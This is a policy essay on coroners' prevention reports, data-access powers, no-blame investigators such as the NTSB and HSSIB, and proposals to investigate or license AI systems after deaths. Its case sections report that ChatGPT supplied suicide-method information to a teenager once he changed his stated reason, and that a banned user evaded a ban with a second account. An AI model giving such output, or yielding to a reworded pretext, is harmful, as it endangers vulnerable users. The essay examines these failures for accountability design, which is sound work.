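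Coroners must report a risk even if it didn't cause the death under investigation. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*, an article on the law of inquests, traces this rule through several reforms. Juries could once attach safety advice, known as riders, to their verdicts. A reform in 1980 replaced riders with a power for coroners to report risks of similar deaths. Since 2013 coroners have had a duty to report risks, including those unlike the one that killed the person. If the coroner in the lamotrigine case learned that the surgery's phone system often cut off urgent callers, the coroner would have to report it even though this patient's call had gone through.

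The article adds that people often wrongly call these reports recommendations. A coroner describes a danger and says that someone should act, but the recipient chooses the remedy.

A coroner can require a reply to a report but cannot order changes. After sending the report, the coroner can extend the deadline for replying but has no legal power to do anything further, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, citing the Chief Coroner's annual report. The law sets no penalty for failing to reply, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Coroner statistics for 2025 England and Wales*. The main pressure is publicity. Every six months the judiciary publishes a list of missing replies, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, and the June 2026 edition includes NHS England.

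Coroners issued 569 prevention reports in 2023, 713 in 2024 and 654 in 2025. In 2024 that was about one for every fifty inquests.

### What happens to the reports

Many recipients don't reply. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found no response to 1,495 reports (28% of the total) and only partial responses to another 741 (14%), according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Nobody officially monitors whether recipients do what they promise.

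Response rates vary by recipient. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of coroners' reports about blood-thinning drugs, found that NHS bodies had replied to 60 of the 118 reports they received, government departments and local authorities to 5 of 17, private companies to 1 of 4, and professional bodies and regulators to 4 of 21. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had received two of these reports and replied to neither.

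*Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* looked at reports on 219 deaths and found that fewer than half of the recipients had responded or had their responses published. It couldn't tell recipients who never replied from those whose replies weren't published, so some of the missing replies may exist. Durran's letter suggests the problem is more mundane, since coroners' offices are chronically short of resources and don't always have the right address.

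A recipient can also meet the 56-day deadline with a useless reply. According to the review *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, Baker and colleagues (2023) read 210 responses to 214 reports about deaths linked to mental health. They found generic answers that ignored the coroner's concerns, descriptions of existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and attempts to shift the blame to other organisations.

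In King's College London's *Coroners' advice to prevent future maternal deaths ignored*, Georgia Richards, who founded the tracker, reports that coroners repeatedly raised the same issues across 29 prevention reports from 2013 to 2023 that mentioned a death during or soon after pregnancy. The opioid study found the same pattern, with repeated failures to monitor patients, arrange follow-up and keep accurate records.

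This is good evidence that the reports don't reliably solve the problems they describe, but weaker evidence that they achieve nothing. A hospital that fixes a problem after a coroner's report may never appear in another one, so these studies mostly capture the failures. Coroners also differ widely in how readily they write reports, so it is hard to measure danger by the number of reports. Nobody is responsible for checking what each recipient changed, which would be necessary to know how many deaths the reports prevent.

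### The death of John Lawler

John Lawler, 80, visited the York clinic of a chiropractor, Arleen Scholten, on 11 August 2017 because of back pain. He became seriously ill while she was manipulating his spine and died in hospital the next day. The police, a coroner and the chiropractors' regulator considered the case.

At the inquest in 2019, the coroner, Jonathan Heath, heard from Lawler's widow and from experts on spinal manipulation. Lawler's family wanted a conclusion of unlawful killing, but Heath gave a narrative conclusion that Lawler had died from complications of the treatment. Parts of Lawler's spine had calcified with age, which made it more fragile, and nobody had taken an X-ray before the treatment.

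| Body | Main question | What it could do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police and prosecutors | Did anyone commit a crime? | Bring charges | No charges |
| Coroner | How did Lawler die? | State the cause and report risks to others | Death from complications of treatment; a prevention report |
| General Chiropractic Council | Did the chiropractor commit misconduct? | Restrict or end her right to practise | Cleared of misconduct in 2021 |

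These results are consistent, because a treatment can kill a patient without amounting to a crime or professional misconduct. But if the regulator had been the only body to investigate, the public record would mainly show that a chiropractor had done nothing seriously wrong. The inquest established that the treatment had led to Lawler's death, and it prompted calls for chiropractors to X-ray similar patients before treating them. A sanction would have affected only one chiropractor, but that change would affect every chiropractor who treats older people.

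### Deaths that involve online platforms

Heath could hear from Lawler's widow, and doctors could examine Lawler's injuries. But when someone dies after months of online activity, much of the evidence is on a company's servers, often in another country.

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017. In 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He sent a prevention report to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the government. He asked the government to consider an independent regulator for online content and laws to protect children from it, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

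Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the next year and put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of enforcing it. The bill was already before Parliament when the coroner wrote his report. His inquest probably helped build support for it, but it is hard to say whether the inquest had any further effect.

Section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gave coroners a new way to get evidence from online services. A coroner investigating a child's death can send Ofcom a Schedule 5 notice, and Ofcom can then require a service to provide information about the child's use of it, including what the child saw and posted and how an algorithm selected the material. Ofcom can take enforcement action against a company that refuses. It can also help the coroner decide what to ask for. For example, the Chief Coroner's guidance suggests that a description of how a recommendation system works may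 be more useful than its code.

### Leo Barber

Leo Barber, a 16-year-old from south London, died by suicide in November 2023 after his mental health deteriorated severely. The assistant coroner, Edmund Gritt, found that a website where people discuss suicide had probably reinforced Leo's decision and so contributed to his death. Gritt saw no direct encouragement on the site, and thought Leo had gone there because he was already suicidal.

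Gritt used the section 101 route to seek evidence from Google about Leo's online activity, but received nothing. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025), he wrote that he understood Google's position to be that the data belonged to Google LLC, an American company outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and that American law prohibited it from complying. He took no view on whether that was legally correct.

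The police could examine Leo's online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Gritt wrote that his investigation would otherwise have been "frustrated and incomplete". Even with this access, he had no evidence of what else Leo had read on the site, though Leo's posts showed that he had read other material there.

Gritt sent the report to Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland in October 2025. He argued that inquests collectively reduce the risk of future deaths, so a gap in a coroner's access to data is itself dangerous. When Google failed to provide evidence, his formal remedy was a letter that Google had to answer but did not have to act on.

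Ofcom's figures are hard to reconcile with this account. In response to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom reported that every service it had approached under section 101 since April 2024 had provided at least some of the information it requested. Its list includes one request from South London in 2025. Either that request was not the one Gritt describes, or Ofcom and Gritt mean different things by "response".

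### The Roome judgment

Julian Sweeney, known as Jools, was 14 when he died in April 2022. His inquest that September lasted less than half an hour, and no witness gave evidence in person. The coroner recorded how he was found and that his family could offer no explanation.

His mother, Ellen Roome, came to believe that nobody had investigated properly. She sold her business and began her own investigation. In *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026), the High Court described how little the police had been able to see. A detective with no training in digital forensics had looked through Jools's phone by hand. She couldn't check his Snapchat account because it was logged out. TikTok wouldn't give her data without a court order, which she couldn't get because she wasn't investigating a serious enough crime. The detective knew of one TikTok account, but Roome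 later identified two more. The coroner never contacted TikTok.

Roome obtained some data from TikTok, which showed about 30 logins a day. Investigators she hired also found that an apparent fraudster had approached Jools on Instagram a week before he died. Jools may have clicked on a link and lost control of his account.

In July 2026 the court quashed the original inquest and ordered a new one. It did not find that TikTok had contributed to the death, and the judges thought some of the arguments made for Roome were close to speculation. Several of their reasons for ordering a new inquest had nothing to do with social media. For example, the police had never interviewed some witnesses. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) therefore warns against drawing general rules from the case. But it also points out that a coroner can't know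 how useful the data will be before seeing it, so it is difficult to justify not asking for it.

Four years later, the new coroner can ask TikTok for evidence, but the company no longer has some of it. TikTok's lawyer told the court that the company had deleted certain behavioural data under its normal retention policy before anyone notified it of the death. It still had other records, including logins and lists of liked videos.

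### Preserving a dead child's data

Since 30 September 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to ask Ofcom to send a "data preservation notice" to an online service. The service must then keep whatever it holds about the child for a year, and the coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time. The coroner doesn't need to show that the data is relevant. The notice only stops the service from deleting the data, and the coroner can decide later whether to ask for it.

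The notice works only if the company can find the right account and still has the data. Children may have accounts their parents don't know about, and some companies delete data very quickly. The Chief Coroner therefore advises coroners to ask the family about internet use early, and to request a notice whenever they can't rule out that the data matters.

Few coroners requested notices at first. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that coroners were not routinely requesting them and that Ofcom was not routinely using its power to gather information (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government replied that the Chief Coroner and Ofcom had published guidance.

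Ofcom's figures support the complaint. Coroners in only 18 areas made preservation requests between the end of September 2025 and late May 2026. They made 26 requests in 2025 and 93 in 2026, all before April. One death can lead to requests about several services, so the number of children involved is probably much smaller. There were only 13 requests for the information itself in just over two years.

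Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, known as Jools' Law, would make data preservation the default. A senior coroner who learns of the death of a child aged between 5 and 17 would have to notify Ofcom within five working days, unless the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant to it. Ofcom would then tell online services to keep the data for an initial six months. Doughty Street Chambers noted in July 2026 that the duty had not yet come into force.

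Even then, the scheme would leave out many deaths that involve chatbots. It covers only children, so if Bowen Wan, who was 31, had died in England, it would not have helped the coroner. The coroner would still have had the general Schedule 5 powers, but they would have been just as hard to use against an American company. Ofcom can also write a report to help a coroner investigate a death at any age, but by July 2026 it had never issued one.

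The scheme also applies only to services that Ofcom regulates. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if its users interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The Act may therefore apply differently to a chatbot inside a social network than to a freestanding one such as ChatGPT, as Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* explains. ChatGPT may still fall at least partly within the Act because it can search the web. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the online safety rules to more chatbots, according to the law firm Wiggin, but this doesn't help a coroner until ministers use that power.

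### Luca Cella Walker

An inquest in Winchester in March 2026 dealt with a chatbot's answers. Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, had died by suicide in May 2025. His parents said they had known nothing about his mental health struggles. The court heard that a culture of bullying at his former school had been a "formative" factor in those struggles.

Police detective Garry Knight told the inquest that Luca had asked ChatGPT for advice on suicide in the hours before he died. ChatGPT suggested that he contact a helpline, but provided the information after he gave another reason for asking, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way to take his life* (2026). The evidence seems to have come from a forensic examination of his devices. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news adds that investigators recovered his phone and found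 14 farewell messages on it.

The ChatGPT conversation showed the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, what Luca had asked and what ChatGPT had answered. A conversation on a phone can't show which model version wrote the answers, or whether any of OpenAI's filters flagged them. The Guardian's account mentions no evidence from OpenAI. Particle.news reports that the company said it was improving how ChatGPT detects distress, but this was a public comment that nobody at the inquest could question.

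Wilkinson said ChatGPT had shown "an element of worry" about why Luca was asking, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was concerned about the effect of AI software, but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. The press accounts mention no prevention report, and his remark suggests he didn't intend to write one.

His reluctance is understandable, since a coroner in Winchester can't regulate an AI company in California. But a coroner can write a prevention report without knowing the solution or having any power over the recipient. Gritt had written to Google five months earlier, after Google had given him nothing. Wilkinson could have asked OpenAI why changing the stated reason for a question was enough to get an answer, and whether its newer models behaved differently. OpenAI would have had a legal duty to reply, although that duty might have been hard to enforce.

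### The Tumbler Ridge inquest in Canada

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed two adults and six children at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Nine people died in all. OpenAI had previously banned one of the attacker's ChatGPT accounts for breaking its rules but had not told the police, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The company later said the attacker had got around the ban with a second account.

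British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI and mental health care. A jury of five to seven members of the public can make recommendations (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Baidwan told reporters that the inquest is "not a fault-finding process", according to Barrie 360, and English coroners do not assign blame either.

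The Tumbler Ridge inquest could examine what the company knew and what its staff decided to do, which the Winchester inquest apparently did not. But CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* reports that Baidwan said he cannot compel OpenAI to take part because it is an American firm. He expects most businesses to cooperate because it is in their interest. That may well be true of a company facing public anger over a mass shooting, but it is less likely after a single death that attracts little attention, when the company may have more to lose by opening its records than by staying away.

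## Investigation without blame, and whether to separate it from discipline

A coroner can't decide liability, but lawyers can use what an inquest uncovers. Some other investigators work under stricter rules that limit how courts, employers and regulators can use the evidence. They carry out no-blame investigations, which look for causes and remedies and cannot legally decide liability. The method is best established in aviation, and several proposals for an AI investigator borrow from it.

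### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, licenses pilots and fines airlines. An NTSB investigation normally ends with a short statement of the accident's "probable cause" and recommendations.

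Nobody has to follow the NTSB's recommendations. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) contrasts the NTSB with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can enforce safety standards for cars. Persuasion can be very slow. The NTSB began asking for systems that automatically stop a train before a collision in about 1970, but Congress required them only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. Still, airline deaths have fallen since the 1970s and railway deaths have roughly halved. In The Regulatory Review's *How Transportation Safety Review Can Play a Role in Regulating Law Enforcement*, the economist Paul Heaton gives the NTSB some of the credit, though he accepts that many other factors contributed.

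Federal law prevents anyone suing for damages over an accident from using the NTSB's report as evidence. The NTSB interprets this ban as covering its conclusions about the cause but not its investigators' factual reports. A family suing an airline can therefore use the investigators' measurements of the wreckage, but must hire its own experts to argue why the plane crashed.

The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and can't keep an expert on every engine and control system, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others to join the investigation as "parties". Their engineers examine the evidence in groups led by NTSB staff. The parties can submit their views on the cause, but they don't write the finding, and they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The NTSB can remove a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's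 Autopilot system after Tesla published its own account of the crash, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

The party system brings in the people who know the machine best, but they work for a company that may be at fault. On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island soon after take-off, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded four years later that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. Air conditioning units under the tank had heated the fuel. Boeing was a party to the investigation. In 1980 it had studied how fuel heated up in the centre tank of a military 747 for the US Air Force, but the investigators didn't receive the study until 1999. Boeing called the delay an oversight, while its critics suspected something worse.

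Either explanation is a problem for an investigator who relies on a manufacturer's help. The NTSB could demand documents, but it couldn't ask for a study it didn't know about. Someone investigating an AI system would depend even more on its developer, because outsiders can at least test a piece of an aircraft themselves.

### Protected testimony in England

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in the NHS and in private healthcare. It began work in October 2023, replacing an earlier body that Jeremy Hunt had set up as health secretary. Both followed the model of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the British counterpart of the NTSB's aviation arm. HSSIB has about 50 staff and can enter premises, demand documents and compel health workers to cooperate. In return, it must keep what they tell it confidential. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces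 and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* calls this arrangement a legal "safe space".

Suppose HSSIB investigates telephone advice about epilepsy drugs and interviews a doctor who told a patient to stop taking lamotrigine. The doctor admits not opening the patient's record because there were forty calls to get through that morning. The *Health and Care Act 2022* bars HSSIB from passing this statement to the doctor's employer or the GMC, and the GMC can't use its own legal powers to obtain it from HSSIB. An investigator who knowingly leaks the statement commits an offence and can be fined. According to HSSIB's *Sharing information*, the published report won't name the doctor or the surgery, and courts can't usually admit the report as evidence. But the GMC can still question the doctor and get the call record from the surgery.

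The protection has exceptions. Under Schedule 14 to the *Health and Care Act 2022*, HSSIB can disclose protected material to someone who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. Anyone can also ask the High Court for the material. The court must decide whether the interests of justice outweigh the harm to patient safety and the risk that future witnesses will stay silent. The government originally wanted to give coroners access without this test, but the MDU, which defends doctors, campaigned against this.

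A court can protect what witnesses tell safety investigators and still release recordings. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked the High Court for material held by the air accident investigators. The court refused to release what the pilot had told them, because disclosure might deter others from speaking, but it did release film from the cockpit. A body investigating AI outputs could follow the same principle. A chat log exists whether or not anyone feels safe to speak, so there is much less reason to keep it secret than an engineer's account of a meeting.

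Secrecy can be hard on the people an investigation is supposed to help. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)* describes one of the law firm's clients, who had asked HSSIB's predecessor for documents and arguably had a right to see them. In the firm's view, the 2022 Act took that right away.

In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to abolish HSSIB and move its work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that ministers dropped the plan in October after months of opposition. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) has confirmed the change in its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), so HSSIB remains independent.

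### Do protected people say more?

The usual argument for separating investigation from discipline has three premises: people disclose more when nobody can use what they say against them, their disclosures help reveal causes, and the threat of discipline keeps them quiet. If all three are true, a body that both investigates and punishes will miss causes that a separate investigator would find.

Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told MPs that staff often tell her investigators things they wouldn't tell a regulator, according to a hearing transcript from UK Parliament. When HSSIB starts an investigation, she said, other organisations get in touch and ask it to visit them too. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but people in aviation report much the same. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chair, credits legal protection with producing a "flood" of voluntary reports about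 errors and near misses, as Jaklevic (2023) recounts in *Will a 'National Patient Safety Board,' modeled after the NTSB, actually fly?*

Protection has worked less well for American hospitals. A 2005 law lets them report errors confidentially to special research groups, with protection against lawsuits. Jaklevic notes that by 2018, about 40% of the hospitals that Medicare pays still weren't reporting to these groups. Mandatory reporting seems to produce more reports. Dixon and Frase cite a comparison from New York, where a mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national scheme collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary scheme covers only deaths and severe or permanent harm, which explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

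These findings are compatible because confidentiality can help a nurse who already wants to talk, but it gives a hospital little reason to fill in an optional form.

England's maternity investigations may offer a better test. They operate without a safe space, so courts can use their evidence, as MPs heard in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026). The law firm Clyde & Co (2023) describes a case in which a court ordered the disclosure of evidence midwives had given to safety investigators. If midwives are still as open as HSSIB's witnesses, the legal protection matters less than its supporters think.

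### Does disclosure reveal causes?

Sometimes only the people involved can explain what happened. National guidance tells mental health staff not to use risk assessment tools to judge whether a patient will self-harm, but HSSIB found that everyone was using them. Staff gave two reasons, which Benneyworth described to MPs in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026). They couldn't get past the software's first screen without ticking a risk box, and they feared having to explain to a coroner why they hadn't done an assessment. An investigator could have found the software problem by looking at a computer, but would probably have missed the fear of coroners.

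Testimony helps less in explaining an AI output. Nobody at OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's replies to Bowen Wan, so nobody there can confess to writing them. Employees could still explain the human decisions, such as why the company released that version, whether anyone had warned that it encouraged people too readily, and what happened to any such warning. Those answers might do more to prevent another death than a precise account of how the model generated the replies.

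Investigators can also find a cause without anyone fixing it. Hunt told MPs that thirty public inquiries over thirty years had produced 1,400 recommendations, and that hospitals often do very little about the ones they receive. HSSIB limits its recommendations by addressing them only to national bodies, and had made 39 by June 2026. Benneyworth told the UK Parliament hearing that one of them, about tears in the body's main artery, saves 300 lives a year, but that is little evidence of how well the other 38 have worked.

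### Does discipline keep people quiet?

Hunt gave MPs the example of a surgeon who makes a mistake after a bad night's sleep. The surgeon can admit this to HSSIB, which can then look for ways to stop tired surgeons from operating. If the investigator were part of the regulator, the surgeon might worry that the regulator would criticise the hospital, which would then fire the surgeon. A law preventing this would help only if the surgeon believed it worked. Benneyworth thinks an email from a CQC address would be enough to change the conversation.

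But discipline doesn't always reward silence, since medical tribunals give doctors credit for admitting an error and retraining. The incentive to speak up depends on how and when the regulator responds to an admission. A junior doctor deciding whether to speak the day after a patient's death may not be much reassured by credit that a tribunal will give two years later.

Lawsuits can also keep people quiet, and separating the investigator from the regulator does not prevent them. Hospitals in England have a legal duty to tell families the truth when something goes badly wrong. But Hunt, who introduced the duty, says hospitals' lawyers routinely advise them to say nothing because a court case may follow.

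### Whether the argument works for companies

The argument for separating investigation from discipline is mostly about individuals who are afraid of being punished. But an AI company has lawyers who can weigh each disclosure against the lawsuits it may encourage, the likely effect on investors and the chance of anyone finding out otherwise. The company may stay silent even when the investigator has no power to punish it, because others have that power.

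The law could give the company much wider protection, including immunity from lawsuits over anything it reveals. That might produce more disclosure, but a lawsuit is currently the main way for a family like Wan's to get evidence and compensation. Families would lose a lot in exchange for the company's cooperation, when the law could instead order the company to hand over its records.

A developer might also use this protection to hide documents, giving its most embarrassing emails to the investigator in the hope that no court would see them. The English law avoids this by protecting HSSIB's copy of a document but not the hospital's. An AI law would need the same rule.

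Employees are in a different position from their company. An engineer who thinks managers ignored a safety test has reason to fear them, but they may never learn about a confidential interview. HSSIB's rules would suit this engineer well, although in a team of six the company might guess who talked. It therefore makes sense to protect what employees tell an investigator while compelling the company to produce its logs, test results and internal messages. The argument for separating investigation from discipline supports protecting employees, but it doesn't justify leniency toward the company.

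### The case against investigators without power

In December 2022, Representative Nanette Barragán introduced a bill to create a National Patient Safety Board. Supporters first presented the board as an NTSB for hospitals, but it would have lacked some of the NTSB's most important powers. As Jaklevic explains, the board would have needed a hospital's permission to investigate and couldn't have named any hospital in its reports. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and it names the companies involved.

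Some patients' advocates thought this gave away too much. Helen Haskell, whose 15-year-old son died after routine surgery, said that hospitals shouldn't be able to "sweep things under the rug". Karen Wolk Feinstein, who led the campaign for the board, replied that hospitals would scrub their records if the reports were public, and that the board wouldn't be created without their support. Her second point is about politics rather than safety. Hospitals and other healthcare organisations spent $220 million on lobbying Congress in 2022, and a bill designed to win their support was likely to be lenient with them. AI developers could ask for similar concessions and use the same language about learning and trust.

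President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to study major computer security failures. It was also modeled on the NTSB but had different weaknesses. It had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It was still tough on Microsoft in 2024, when it found that a series of avoidable errors by the company had let Chinese hackers read US officials' emails. Microsoft cooperated with the review, perhaps because the government is an important customer.

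In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American phone companies. Because the board existed by presidential order, the administration didn't need to ask Congress. By contrast, British ministers needed an Act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB, which gave MPs, peers and patient groups months to object. A body that investigates AI will sometimes embarrass a government as well as a company, so it should be created by statute.

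### Two proposals for AI

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call for an independent agency to investigate AI incidents in the United States. Their proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. Companies report certain kinds of incident because the law requires it. They can report others voluntarily, and members of the public can report harm directly.
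2. The agency investigates "significant" incidents. Dixon and Frase leave the definition of the term to a later classification scheme.
3. Investigators look for the root cause. Developers have to design their systems to help them, possibly with an equivalent of a flight recorder that captures a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during the incident.
4. The agency recommends safety rules, which policymakers can adopt or reject.

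The proposal is strongest on evidence, because it would require developers to prepare for an investigation before anything went wrong. It is less clear about blame. Dixon and Frase want the agency to keep companies "accountable" as well as find causes, but an agency that publicly holds a company to account may struggle to persuade the company's engineers that it isn't looking for someone to blame.

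The Aspen Policy Academy, a US training programme, published a more modest plan in March 2026. Michelle Sipics, a fellow there, wrote it for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office lets companies test AI products under agreements that relax some legal requirements in return for negotiated limits, safeguards and reporting, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* explains.

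StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes Sipics's plan. A company that joins would sign a pledge to publish the findings of any investigation, much as the NTSB publishes its own. If the company's system causes direct harm through its development, deployment or outputs, state officials would investigate with developers and industry experts. They would look for root causes and ways to prevent a repeat, not for grounds to punish the company.

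This plan resembles the NTSB's party system, but it lacks an independent investigator like the NTSB. The office that agreed to a company's safeguards would also help decide whether they had failed, and it might be reluctant to find that they had been inadequate from the start. The plan also covers only companies that want something from Utah, such as a special exemption. OpenAI didn't need one for ChatGPT to talk to Bowen Wan, so a scheme like this probably wouldn't have reached her case. Still, a state could try the plan without waiting for Congress, and the pledge would at least commit companies to publication before they knew what an investigation would find.

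### Three ways to organise the work

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. An investigative body also needs a clear goal, because one built to encourage candour will look different from one built to punish dangerous companies. A government that wants both could organise the work in at least three ways.

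| Design | Example | Main attraction | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One body investigates and disciplines | The abandoned plan to put HSSIB inside the CQC | Findings lead directly to action | Witnesses may not trust it |
| Two bodies with a legal wall between them | HSSIB and the CQC today | Witnesses can speak more freely | The regulator may ignore the findings |
| Existing regulators investigate in their own sectors | NHTSA and automated cars | Expertise and legal powers already exist | Nobody sees the whole pattern |

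The case for one body is better than its critics sometimes allow. Penny Dash, who recommended the HSSIB merger in a government review, counted some 150 to 160 organisations with a role in the quality of English healthcare. She told MPs that the CQC sees problems across the system and could direct investigators to the ones that need close study. The government also argued, in DHSC's original fact sheet, that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator.

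Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) describes the government's plan to protect witnesses with an "internal wall". According to Patient Safety Learning, the CQC warned that its regulatory staff might go to the High Court to demand evidence that its own investigators were fighting to protect. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports that the CQC hadn't yet found a practical arrangement that would completely resolve the conflict. The merger would also have made it harder to investigate the CQC. Carl Macrae, a professor who studies safety, pointed out to MPs that HSSIB examines regulators as well as hospitals. If an AI regulator approved a model that later gave lethal advice, somebody outside the regulator should be able to investigate why it was approved.

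Sector regulators already do some of this work. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and Dixon and Frase say it recorded 522 between that July and May 2023. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more of these cars were on the road by 2023, but the order clearly gave NHTSA much more information. The approach suits cars because one agency is responsible for them. A chatbot that is too eager to agree with its users might give one person bad advice about medication and another bad advice about a pension. A health regulator and a financial regulator could each investigate one case competently and never discover that both had the same cause.

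Separate bodies for investigation and discipline therefore seem best for general-purpose chatbots, with sector regulators supplying expertise when a case needs it. The investigative body should not share its interviews with employees with the disciplinary body, but the disciplinary body should be able to obtain logs and company documents itself.

The separation between investigation and discipline also needs a wide exception for continuing danger. The model behind a harmful output may still be answering millions of people during the investigation, whereas a hospital investigator may be studying an error that happened months ago on one ward. HSSIB's exception for serious and continuing risks would cover this, but HSSIB uses its disclosure powers sparingly. An AI investigator might have to warn the developer or the regulator in a large share of its cases, long before it had worked out the cause,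 and employees should know that before they agree to talk.

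## Whether an AI model can be treated as a practitioner

A disciplinary body needs a respondent, meaning a person, organisation or licensed system that must answer for what happened. When a doctor gives bad advice about lamotrigine over the phone, the GMC opens a case against that doctor, but when a chatbot gives the same advice, an investigator has to choose the respondent. One group of American researchers has proposed licensing AI systems much as states license doctors, and a think tank has drafted a bill to license the companies that run them. Utah already lets software renew prescriptions, despite objections from the state's medical board.

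### The argument for the analogy

The argument for treating AI like a professional goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems now do work that only professionals used to do.
2. Regulators judge professionals case by case, because clients can't tell good work from bad and nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance.
3. Clients are no better at judging an AI system's work, and rules can't cover it any better.
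4. So regulators should judge AI systems case by case too.

AI systems already do some professional work. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, three companies in the state have pilots in which software renews prescriptions, and Nolla Health has one in which software diagnoses mild acne and chooses a treatment for the skin. These are single tasks, whereas a family doctor also examines patients, notices when someone looks worse than last month and rings to check on them. But regulators can judge one piece of work without seeing the whole job, as the GMC can when it investigates a doctor over a single phone call.

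The point at which professional work begins is harder to define, but tailoring advice to one person seems a reasonable threshold. A library book about epilepsy gives medical information and needs no license, but it can't use a reader's dose and symptoms to produce a schedule for stopping a drug, as Bowen Wan's parents allege ChatGPT did. This threshold would, however, cover a great many ordinary chatbot conversations.

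Testing before release, like discipline afterward, can protect people who can't judge what they are getting. Passengers can't inspect a jet engine, so the government certifies it before it flies. Testing suits software even better, because a tester can put thousands of questions to a model before release, which no examiner could do with a doctor. But a test covers only the situations that somebody thought of, and few testers would have written a conversation like Wan's, with years of history behind it. Eric Bressman, who studies health policy at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that models can excel at exam questions and still make things up or flatter their users in practice. In aviation, the government certifies aircraft and the NTSB investigates when they crash.

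Some rules are easy to write in advance. Utah's pilots exclude controlled substances, and Nolla's software must block or refer patients who are pregnant or under 18. Such rules can cover much of what software does when it has one narrow job, but much less of what a general chatbot does, because people can ask it about anything. The case for professional-style judgement is therefore strongest for general chatbots.

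Even if all this is right, discipline may not work on software, mainly because it can't deter a model. A doctor who fears losing a career has a reason to be careful, but a model has no career, so any threat has to be aimed at the people who build and run it. A model also learns nothing from a hearing, but this matters less. Regulators ask whether a doctor has learned from a mistake in order to predict whether it will happen again, and they can test a model for the fault directly.

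Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher in technology ethics, made a broader objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Companies and governments had been publishing ethical principles for AI that resembled medicine's, and he doubted that these would have the same effect. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. They also inherit long-established norms and ways of putting them into practice, and they face legal and professional sanctions. AI developers had nothing comparable. An engineer who ignored a code of ethics would answer to an employer with commercial aims, and no professional body could bar the engineer from practicing.

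This is a good reason not to rely on a code of ethics, but it is a weaker argument against a licensing law, because legislators can create duties and sanctions where an industry has none. Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. A shared aim is harder to create, because a company legally required to put patients first would still have investors to satisfy.

### Bressman's digital licensing board

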